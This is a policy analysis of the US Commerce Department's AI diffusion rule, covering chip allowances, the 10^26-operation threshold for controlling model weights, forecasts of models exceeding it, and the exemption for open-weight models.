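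The schedule is easier to judge in chips and operations than in TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the first allowance of 633 million TPP works out at 40,000 H100s. At 35 percent of full speed, the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, those chips would do the following in 90 days:

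40,000 × (9.89 × 10^14 operations a second) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

BIS published only the TPP figures in the table below. The other two columns repeat this calculation for each quarter.

| Period | Allowance per operator, per country (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
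| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 5.9 × 10^26 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 7.3 × 10^26 |
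| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 | 8.6 × 10^26 |

Every allowance works out to a round number of H100s, so BIS probably set the schedule in chips and then converted it to TPP. An official summary that ML Strategies, a Washington consulting firm, quoted to its clients also gives the final figure as 320,000 advanced chips.

The operations column is rougher. A developer that ran its cluster for 120 days would get a third more operations. One that trained on 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, could get about twice as many, because one 16-bit operation counts as much toward a chip's TPP as two 8-bit ones.

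The allowances grew eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027, or about 2.8 times a year, but unevenly. BIS added 20,000 H100s a quarter during 2025, 50,000 a quarter from spring 2026 to early 2027, then none for the rest of 2027. It set no allowances for later years, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry, and planned to review the allowances annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

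### A controlled model within reach

BIS described 10^26 operations as the scale of the next generation of models. But the first allowance, which was supposed to be a generation behind, was enough to train a model of that size in three months.

The schedule implies a higher estimate of the frontier than the threshold does. If the schedule was meant to keep operators a year behind, BIS thought the most advanced models needed 120,000 H100s in early 2025, because that is how many operators could have in early 2026. A cluster of that size performs about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, about three times the threshold. BIS may have meant 10^26 as the bottom of the next generation's range, which would make the two figures consistent, but it did not explain how they were related.

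An approved Indian operator could therefore have owned enough chips to train a controlled model as soon as it passed its security review. To prevent such training, BIS relied on a condition that barred approved operators from training controlled models outside the listed allies without permission. By 2027, with 320,000 H100s, an operator would have needed only ten or eleven days to reach 10^26 operations, and the condition would have been nearly the only barrier to training controlled models in those countries.

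The allowance also applied separately to each operator in each country, so five approved operators in one country could have owned a combined 1.6 million H100s in 2027. BIS limited the size of the cluster any one company could assemble, which suits a forecast about training runs, but it did not cap a country's total computing power.

Buyers without approval shared the national allocation of about 50,000 H100s, which did not rise between 2025 and 2027. BIS could double it for governments that promised to protect the chips. It wrote that this policy would let users in those countries develop any model "short of the frontier". The allocation was generous in early 2025, because 50,000 H100s in one place could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. By 2027 it would have been less than a sixth of what a single approved operator could have. BIS intended these buyers to fall behind, because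 it wanted them to apply for approval and accept the security conditions.

### What a year's delay was for

The delay in chips was part of the staged release that BIS had in mind, in which governments and developers would study each generation of models before the next step. BIS treated a generation as lasting about a year. That is long enough for tests of hacking ability like those the AI safety institutes ran on o1, but trials with people take longer. Hong's team published its results about half a year after its laboratory trial, and developers had released newer models by then. A government that waited for that kind of evidence would have had less than half the year left to design safeguards.

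The delay in chips would also have been shorter in practice than scheduled, because better algorithms let a smaller cluster do the work of a larger one. The one-year delay applied only to chips. BIS set no end date for the controls on a model's weights, which would last until a published model caught up with the controlled one or BIS changed the rule.

### How the hardware forecast fared

In April 2025, a few months after the rule came out, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which compiled data on about 500 clusters built since 2019. They found that the performance of the leading clusters had grown about 2.5 times a year, slightly slower than the 2.8 times that BIS's schedule assumed. Over two years, performance would grow 6.25 times at the first rate and eight times at the second.

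The starting point was also about right. BIS's schedule implied 120,000 H100s for early 2025. The largest cluster that Pilz's team found, Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, started in 2024 with about 100,000 chips and had about 200,000 by March 2025.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center in September 2026 had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Amazon built it for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, for about $35 billion. BIS's schedule implies 320,000 H100s at the frontier in early 2026, which would grow to about 640,000 by September at a rate of 2.8 times a year. That is close for a forecast made 20 months earlier about a young industry, though the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic can use the site to serve customers as well as to train models.

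Growth may be less regular in the near term. Epoch expected no data center to be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the earlier trend, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown at a similar pace, about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This measures the whole market rather than the largest clusters, so its agreement with Pilz's figure is partly a coincidence. Both figures support BIS's expectation that developers would keep building on a much larger scale.

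### The models that passed 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3 as the first model known to have passed the threshold. It came out in February 2025, five weeks after BIS issued the rule, and Epoch estimated that its training took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Musk had written in early January that Grok 3's pre-training was complete, so its weights probably already existed when BIS published its description of the "next generation".

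xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch estimated that it took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The difference between the two models is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten days after Grok 3 and described as its largest model for chat, probably also exceeded 10^26 operations, but OpenAI has not published a figure. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cited an Epoch count of two publicly available models above 10^26 in April 2025, and GPT-4.5 is the obvious candidate for the one besides Grok 3.

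These estimates fit BIS's phrase "several multiples each year", at least until mid-2025. Epoch found that the operations used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Fivefold annual growth from there gives about 4.5 × 10^26 by February 2025, almost exactly the estimate for Grok 3.

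Growth from one year to the next was much less even:

| Year | Largest known model released that year | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 |

The largest model of 2024 took no more operations to train than the largest of 2023, and then the record rose about tenfold within a few months. No known model was above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024, and the first to pass that threshold used more than four times as many. Given average growth of fivefold a year, BIS might have expected the frontier to pass the threshold gradually during 2024.

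### Has growth in training runs stopped?

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold each year after GPT-4, the largest would by then have taken about 5.6 × 10^27 operations, eleven times as many as Grok 4. On the public record, training runs grew more slowly than BIS forecast, although hardware kept pace with its forecast.

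Part of the gap is probably due to secrecy, because developers publish little about their newest models. But they might also have chosen to train smaller ones. At the ratio of text to weights that Hoffmann's team recommended, a run of 5.6 × 10^27 operations would produce a model with about 6.8 trillion weights and use about 137 trillion tokens of text, nearly nine times as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer would have to find or create that text, and then pay to run a model that needs many more operations for every word it generates.

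In September 2025, Epoch's researchers concluded that OpenAI, by contrast, had probably used fewer operations to train GPT-5, released that August, than GPT-4.5. They argued that OpenAI could improve its models more cheaply by doing more reinforcement learning on a smaller pre-trained model than by pre-training a larger one. They expected total training operations to start growing again soon, because reinforcement learning would use more of them.

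If they were right, and GPT-4.5 was above 10^26 operations while GPT-5 was below it even with reinforcement learning included, OpenAI would have needed a license or an exception to export the older, weaker model but not its successor. The only evidence is that GPT-5 probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the threshold fell between them.

xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had made. BIS's claim about training operations covered only models of the same architecture, so this comparison does not refute it, but it does show that the claim is of little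 help to a regulator comparing models from different companies.

Transformer also reported that the large AI companies were spending a great deal of their computing power on experiments to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said companies want to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a long and expensive training run. These experiments improve the eventual model, but BIS did not mention them in its method for counting a model's training operations, and most of them produce weights that nobody exports.

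Developers are still buying computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Spending doesn't directly measure training operations, and the total includes the cost of serving customers. But growth at this rate would let either company afford a much larger training run than Grok 4's if it thought one was worthwhile. The record for the largest training run was flat in 2024, just before a tenfold jump, so another flat year does not show that the growth BIS expected has ended.

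### How many models would pass the threshold?

BIS did not forecast how many models its control would eventually cover. Kumar and Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Oxford, did so three months later. They expected the computing power that the whole industry uses for AI to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They estimated that the share used to train models for release would fall from 40 percent in 2025 to 30 percent in 2027, and divided that computing power among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. They ran this calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions to get a range for each year.

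A month later, Epoch AI used a different method. It projected how much developers would spend on the largest training run, then estimated how many other models would come close to that run in size. In its median scenario, the largest run would keep growing 4.6 times a year and require a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Spending on the largest cluster would level off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reach about $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

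| Date | Kumar and Manning: models above 10^26 (90 percent range) | Epoch AI: notable models above 10^26 (conservative to aggressive scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | about 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| Start of 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528) |

The forecasts are close for 2025 and 2026, but they are not independent, because both teams used Epoch's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. They had fitted the method to data from the same years, however, which makes the test weaker. Some of the ranges were also very wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10^23 operations in 2023.

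Both teams expected more new models to cross the threshold each year than the year before. Even if the largest runs had stopped growing fivefold a year and stayed at Grok 4's level, more companies would have reached 10^26 as chips became cheaper and more plentiful. Kumar and Manning also forecast zero to five models above 10^27 operations by the end of 2026, with a median of two. As of September 2026, no model of that size was known, which is consistent with their forecast but at the bottom of the range.

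The forecasts of models above 10^26 operations include exempt models and Chinese ones that BIS could hardly reach, so not all of them would have needed a license. The forecasts are too low in another respect, because Epoch counted a pre-trained model and everything built on it as one. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, are a single entry. BIS counted operations cumulatively, so a closed model above the threshold would have stayed above it after every round of fine-tuning. A company with one large closed model and ten customized versions would have had eleven sets of controlled weights to track.

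Companies could probably have managed with ten or even eighty controlled models, because License Exception AIA covered most transfers within the allied group. The larger number would have been a problem mainly for BIS. Its officials could have known each of seven models and its developer, but with eighty they would have had to decide much more often whether a closed model was weaker than the best published one, and BIS had chosen no benchmarks for that comparison.

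Kumar and Manning compared the fixed threshold with one set at a tenth of the operations used to train the largest model so far. They estimated that this moving threshold would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The count stays steady because the threshold rises as fast as the largest model's training operations. But someone has to know how many operations that model used. Taking Grok 4 as the largest model, the threshold in September 2026 would have been about 5 × 10^25 operations, half of BIS's figure and about the number used to train Gemini Ultra, which was then nearly three years old.

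### What developers no longer disclose

OpenAI described GPT-3 in enough detail in 2020 for anyone to calculate its training operations. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, the hardware, the number of training operations and the makeup of the training data, citing competition and safety. Meta published the number of operations for Llama 3.1, whose weights it also released, but outsiders usually have to estimate the number for closed models.

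Epoch AI's database lists 70 notable new models for 2023, but only 44 have a known or estimated count of operations. When developers have published the number of weights and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and the length of the run, Epoch AI calculates the operations from those figures. When they have published neither pair, it infers the count from the model's benchmark scores.

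That last method is reasonable for a list of large models, but it assumes that a model with higher scores took more operations to train. If a company trained a very strong model with unusually few operations, the estimate would be too high, and the model would look like one more example of performance rising with operations. Estimates of this kind therefore can't test one of BIS's main assumptions, that operations predict what closed models can do.

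In a comment on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, a reader guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos might have about ten trillion weights, because a model of that size would suit the memory of Google's newest AI chips, and might use around 800 billion of those weights for each token. If so, BIS's formula gives about 4.8 × 10^12 operations per token, and pre-training on 21 trillion tokens, about a third more than Meta used for Llama 3.1, would have reached 10^26. That makes it easy to believe that Mythos is above the threshold, but every input is a guess, and the comment gives no figure for how much text Anthropic used.

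Estimates are good enough to classify models far from the threshold. Grok 3 would have been above 10^26 even if Epoch's figure were four times too high. But if an estimate could be off by a factor of two, a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 could be on either side of the threshold, and outsiders could not tell whether its developer was obeying the control.

The government could survey developers through BIS instead of depending on such estimates until 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the survey, one week after BIS issued the diffusion rule. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a general-purpose model meets the Act's threshold, but does not require them to publish the number of operations used.

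## Why were open-weight models exempt?

BIS left every open-weight model out of the control, even though outsiders can count the training operations of these models more easily than those of closed ones. Developers who release their weights usually also publish the model's size and the amount of training text. The exemption was the legal default, because the EAR do not cover published technology. BIS also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks, and it saw little point in controlling a closed model when anyone could download a better open-weight one.

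### The rule on published technology

Unclassified technology falls outside the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Someone can meet this condition by posting a file on a public website, putting it in a public library, presenting it at an open conference or selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one. A chemist can therefore publish a paper without a license, even if she might have needed one to email it to a laboratory in China.

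BIS classified model weights as technology, so once a developer published them, they were no longer subject to the EAR and needed no license.

However, BIS wrote this rule and has made exceptions to it. eCFR lists two, for certain encryption software and for computer files used to make guns. The gun exception dates from January 2020 and applies to files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine can use directly to produce a firearm or its frame. A lawsuit delayed part of the change until 26 May 2021. In June, BIS announced in the Federal Register (2021) that anyone seeking a license for such files should apply to the Commerce Department.

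The gun files are a fairly close precedent for model weights, because a machine can use either without anyone having to understand the contents. When BIS amended the same part of the regulations in January 2025 to add its foreign direct product rule for weights, it could also have added a third exception. The rule on publication exempted open weights by default, but that doesn't explain why BIS chose to leave them exempt.

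### The encryption cases

A third exception would probably have ended up in court, as the encryption controls did. In the early 1990s the State Department required export licenses for weapons and, under the same rules, for encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and sued over the licensing requirement.

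In 1996 a federal district court ruled that the source code of the encryption program Snuffle, the version people write and read, was speech protected by the First Amendment. The court then struck down the State Department's rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department that December, according to the appeal opinion.

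The Commerce Department treated posting encryption code on a website as an export unless the author took precautions against foreign downloads. The Bureau of Industry and Security still uses this definition, but it exempts published source code that meets certain conditions. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the Commerce Department on the same ground, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) reported.

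In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling on 30 September, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the larger panel had ruled.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case, and in 2000 another federal appeals court concluded that the First Amendment protects source code. According to the opinion, *Junger v. Daley* (vLex), the Commerce Department had amended its rules after the judges heard the arguments. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the license requirement was unconstitutional.

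These cases gave BIS reason to expect a serious challenge if it required a license to publish weights, but they do not show that BIS would have lost. Courts called source code speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, whereas nobody writes a model's weights by hand or reads them for their meaning. The dissenting judge in Bernstein's case considered even source code mainly a functional tool, and Internet Library reports that a judge in the majority found merit in this view. In favor of treating weights as speech, researchers study them and publish what they find, and BIS counted such research among the benefits of openness.

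BIS did not mention the First Amendment when it explained the exemption, so it is only an inference that the risk of a lawsuit influenced its decision.

### What BIS weighed

The Bureau of Industry and Security determined that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". It expected small research groups to use open models to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks. It also noted that some small companies have expertise the large developers lack, and that many of the best translation applications came from small firms using open-weight models. When weights are public, governments and independent researchers can also examine a model's risks for themselves.

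BIS contrasted open-weight models with closed ones, which it thought useful only to the developer, those who negotiate with developers or deployers, and thieves. This understates how many people benefit from closed models, because millions use them through apps and APIs, which BIS deliberately left unrestricted. Open weights mainly help people who need to retrain a model, study its internals or run it on their own machines, such as a hospital that cannot send patient records to another company.

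In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption had no immediate effect. BIS also judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because they had been trained with less computing power and partly because closed developers had secret methods for getting better models from the same number of operations.

But BIS justified the control on closed models by what the next generation would be able to do, and the exemption for open models by how strong they were at the time. If the next generation of closed models was going to be dangerous, open models of the same strength would presumably follow, and BIS did not explain what it would do when they did. It promised only that the government would keep monitoring the risks, citing a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA),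 the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy.

### NTIA's test of marginal risk

Biden's October 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) nine months after the order.

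NTIA focused on marginal risk, the extra danger that comes from making weights public. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future open models and goes beyond the risk from open models that are already public.

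A developer might plan to publish a model that can help a novice fix a failed step in making a toxin. The model meets the first condition if closed models with working safeguards would refuse to help. It meets the second if the novice could not easily find the same help online, which RAND and OpenAI tried to measure in experiments. It fails the third if an older open model already gives equally good advice, because withholding the new one would not make anyone safer.

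The third condition is reasonable for any single release but weak when developers publish many models in succession. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass the test even though the total increase in danger is large. NTIA partly anticipated this, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

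OpenAI used similar reasoning when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. They concluded that this version stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold and might slightly, but not substantially, increase the biological abilities available in open models.

In July 2024, NTIA was less worried about the risk than BIS was six months later. NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. BIS wrote that models below the threshold had already "shown concerning capabilities". The two agencies belong to the same department, but BIS did not explain the difference. It may have relied on new tests or classified information, or had a different danger in mind,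 such as hacking.

### When NTIA would restrict open weights

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude that the government should restrict open weights, or that it should never do so. It advised officials to monitor the risks rather than impose restrictions now, while keeping that option open, because a ban would cut off the research needed to judge whether it was justified and might drive investment abroad. If other countries kept publishing weights, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. NTIA's fact sheet (2024) limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

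Monitoring meant choosing indicators for each risk and setting the level at which officials would consider acting. NTIA illustrated this with a weapon that somebody might make with a model's help. The two indicators were how much training the person would need and how hard it would be to get the materials. The table shows when NTIA's illustration included restricting open weights among the options:

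| Where someone can get the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | yes | yes | no | no |

In most of these cases, officials could restrict the materials instead of the model. NTIA stressed that it was showing how a decision might work, not recommending these thresholds. Even so, the illustration is far more specific than anything BIS published about the dangers of closed models, and it bases the decision on what a person can do with a model rather than on how many operations went into training it.

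NTIA thought a count of training operations could help officials pick out models for closer scrutiny, but that better algorithms would gradually make any threshold out of date. Its example was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks with about a ninth as many weights.

The plan required the government to monitor these risks and respond to them, but NTIA acknowledged that the United States did not yet have the capacity to do so for many of them. It also pointed out that officials might not find evidence to justify a restriction until a dangerous model was already public.

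### When a better model is free

BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model because it thought nobody would have an "incentive to divert" them. A hostile government has little reason to steal a model if it can download a stronger one.

A closed model weaker than the best open model is usually not worth stealing. But BIS measured strength by an average or aggregate of benchmarks, and a model can be weak overall and still be unusually good at something dangerous. For example, a closed model trained on unpublished data about toxins might score below the best open model on general tests and still be worth stealing. NTIA also noted that, according to OpenAI, groups linked to foreign governments had used ChatGPT in cyber operations. It inferred that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available, perhaps because a hosted service is easier to use.

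The argument also does not justify publishing a new open model that is stronger than everything else available. Publication would remove an attacker's reason to steal the model only by letting them download it.

### Publishing to everyone, licensing for one

An American company needed a license to give a Brazilian university a copy of a controlled model, and BIS would deny the application by default. The company could instead post the weights on a public website without a license. Anyone with an internet connection could then download them, including the university, the Chinese military and terrorist groups.

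BIS's own reasons for the control make the exemption hard to defend. BIS feared the lasting harm from a single theft, but publishing weights makes them available to every terrorist organization at once. It also feared that people with the weights would remove a model's safeguards. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Llama 2, an open model, undoing its safety training for less than $200.

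Publishing model weights could also weaken the chip controls. NTIA wrote that countries of concern could use open American models without investing as much in chips, and so avoid controls meant to limit their computing power. If the United States restricts chips to keep China from having advanced models, an American company that publishes one gives China much of what it would have used the chips to build.

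The rule may even have given developers a reason to publish their weights. A developer that kept its weights closed had to meet conditions for storing them abroad and apply for licenses to share them outside the listed allies, while one that published them had neither obligation. Publishing a strong enough model could also exempt competitors' closed models from the control.

The exemption probably gave American companies little incentive to publish their weights. They could already send weights to their own data centers in most countries under License Exception AIA, and publishing a model that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train would mean giving up much of its revenue. Companies that publish weights generally do so for larger commercial reasons, such as winning users from a competitor. A company based in India, for example, had a stronger incentive because it faced a presumption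 of denial if it wanted to share a controlled model with a customer, but few such companies were close to training one.

The inconsistency is harder to defend. One defense is that published weights can benefit thousands of researchers and small companies, rather than the single recipient of a private transfer. The EAR have long exempted other published technology for similar reasons. But someone who reads a published paper on jet engines still needs a factory and skilled engineers to build one, whereas someone who downloads published weights can run them on rented computers.

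A more practical reply is that no open model had reached 10^26 operations, so BIS could wait and end the exemption if one became dangerous. But BIS would have needed to know that such a model was coming. The exemption did not require developers to notify BIS before publishing, and the government lost its mandatory survey of large training runs soon after the rule came out. BIS might therefore have first learned of a dangerous open model from the developer's announcement, when it was too late to control it.

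The exemption is easiest to defend if open models stay well behind closed ones. The control on closed weights then keeps the newest capabilities away from thieves until open models catch up, which gives governments time to prepare.

### How far behind were open models?

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the delay between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model gaining it. It advised the government to measure this delay, because restrictions on open weights work best before an ability becomes public.

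In November 2024, two months before the rule, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. That supported BIS's assumption and roughly matched the year BIS allowed for a generation of models. Epoch later compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks and put the average lag for 2023 to 2025 at about three months. Its figure for 2026 was about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

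Epoch changed its method, so its later estimates do not necessarily mean that the gap shrank from a year to a few months. Benchmarks can also understate the gap, because a developer can train an open model for the tests. But even the top of the institute's range leaves a government little time to respond. NTIA took nine months to produce its report, and BIS said it spent about a year on the interagency study behind the diffusion rule. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability, an open model could have it before either agency finished a comparable study.

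A short lag also makes stolen weights less valuable, because within months anyone, including the thief's rivals, might be able to download something equally good. If a terrorist group wants one particular ability, the control would delay the group by a few months. That might be enough time to warn the makers of vulnerable software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, a week after BIS issued the rule. OpenAI had shown the first version of its reasoning model, o1, just over four months earlier. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition math problems, compared with 79.2 percent for o1, and 71.5 percent on difficult science questions, compared with 75.7 percent for o1.

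This counts against one of the two reasons BIS gave for why open models were weaker. OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained o1 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, so o1 was a good example of the secret methods BIS had in mind. DeepSeek came close to matching o1 and then published a description of its own method. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distillation. If that is true, DeepSeek had help from closed models, but this would not lengthen the lag.

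The public evidence for the other reason, that open models were trained with less computing power, was also thin in January 2025. Llama 3.1 405B had taken about as many operations to train as GPT-4o, the largest known model of 2024, although BIS may have known about larger closed models from its surveys. The gap between open and closed models became obvious only in February, when xAI released Grok 3. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, which took less than a tenth as many operations to train as Llama 3.1 405B.

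That efficiency exposed a flaw in BIS's exclusion for weaker closed models. The exclusion depended on how many operations others would need to match the best published model. Because DeepSeek had described its methods, matching R1 would have taken far fewer than 10^26 operations, so R1 could not exempt any closed model above the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the next month, solved 36.7 percent of the same competition math problems, less than half of R1's score. If GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations to train, as seems likely, BIS would have controlled its weights even if R1 had been better overall. The preamble promised to leave weaker closed models uncontrolled, but the regulation would have done so only if the best open models took a great many operations to match.

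### Support for open models under Trump

The Trump administration went beyond exempting open models and, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, called on the government to encourage them. It argued that they help startups and researchers and could become global standards. It left the decision to publish with the developer and recommended giving startups and academics better access to computing power.

NTIA had made much the same argument a year earlier, expecting that countries with access to American open models would rely less on models from countries of concern. But BIS and NTIA had treated openness as something to permit while more evidence was gathered. The action plan made openness a goal, although it also called for testing advanced models for national security risks.

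By September 2025, the competition in open-weight models was largely Chinese. Stanford researchers found that 63 percent of the new adapted models uploaded that month to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, were based on Chinese models. A US license requirement for publishing weights would have restricted Meta and OpenAI but had little practical effect on the Chinese developers whose models many people were already building on.

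## How was the threshold meant to be revised, and what happened instead?

BIS could change the 10^26 threshold by amending ECCN 4E091, as it can amend any entry on the Commerce Control List. The effective threshold could also rise without an amendment, through the exclusion for closed models weaker than the best published one. The exclusion probably never raised the effective threshold enough to matter, and BIS never amended the number before deleting the entry in November 2026.

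### Amending the number

The Bureau of Industry and Security set no date for reviewing the threshold and no test for deciding when it had become too low. It promised only to "consider alternative approaches" if better measures of capability appeared, which would mean replacing the count of operations rather than raising the threshold. The yearly review it planned for chip allowances did not cover the threshold.

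Raising the threshold would have been legally easy. The Export Control Reform Act calls for rules with "the flexibility to be adapted", and BIS could have put a new one into force without first publishing a draft, as it had done with the diffusion rule.

Choosing the new figure would have been harder. BIS had refused to control models below 10^26 operations because they were already available from foreign sources. By the same reasoning, it should have raised the threshold once foreign developers offered models at or above it. But officials would often have had to estimate how many operations a model's training had used, because many developers do not disclose it.

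The law firm ArentFox Schiff names the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy as sources of technical opinions. BIS gave them a role only in the exclusion, not in changing the 10^26 threshold. In the preamble, it assigned them to determine which open-weight model was the most powerful, but in the regulation it made their opinions optional.

The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That September, the center tested DeepSeek's models against American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the American models ahead on almost all of them. This was close to the comparison BIS had needed, but the center was not trying to estimate how many operations it takes to match DeepSeek, which an exporter would also have needed to know.

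### Where the exclusion would stand now

ArentFox Schiff described the exclusion as letting the scale "float upwards" with published models. How far it would have risen depends first on the size of those models, and the table covers some of the best-documented ones.

| Published model | Weights published | Training operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's own figure |
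| Grok 2 (xAI) | August 2025 | about 3 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | up to about 7.5 × 10^24 | 2.1 million H100-hours at full 16-bit speed |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | about 3.3 × 10^24 | BIS's formula |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | about 3 × 10^24 | BIS's formula, with 32 billion weights used per token and 15.5 trillion tokens |

The best estimate for the largest published model, Llama 3.1, is therefore about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. But BIS tied the exclusion to the most capable published model, which has not been Llama 3.1 since January 2025. DeepSeek's R1 was stronger and took less than a tenth as many pre-training operations.

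BIS said the figure would not fall as algorithms improved, which could mean two things. Each published model's figure might be frozen while a new best model starts a new one, which would put the automatic line around 3 × 10^24 to 10^25. Or the line might never fall, in which case it would have stayed at Llama's level, up to 3.8 × 10^25. Either way, the exclusion would have exempted nothing, because the entry's heading already left every model below 10^26 uncontrolled.

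These estimates could be wrong by a factor of several for newer open models, whose developers often don't report how much text they used, but only a very large error would change the result. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 50 billion weights per token would have to train on about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 21 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning could make up some of the difference, and developers rarely report how many operations they use for it.

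The larger uncertainty comes from BIS's ten percent test for machine-written data, which can add a closed model's training operations to the total. If the best open model gained much of its ability from Claude's answers, as Anthropic and the US agencies allege of several Chinese models, then repeating that method would count as far more than 10^26 operations. An exporter might have argued that this raised the exclusion's limit and released its own closed model. BIS could have answered that the exclusion is based on the *most efficient* published method, and that training from scratch would take fewer counted operations. BIS did not settle the point.

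Publishing a very large model would not necessarily have moved the threshold either. xAI published Grok 2 about a year after it first offered the model to users, when other open models had overtaken it. Releasing old models adds to the number of large published models without changing which one is best. Meta might have raised the figure with Llama 4 Behemoth, which it previewed in April 2025 as its strongest model but never published. Behemoth used 288 billion weights per token, so training it on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, about half the threshold.

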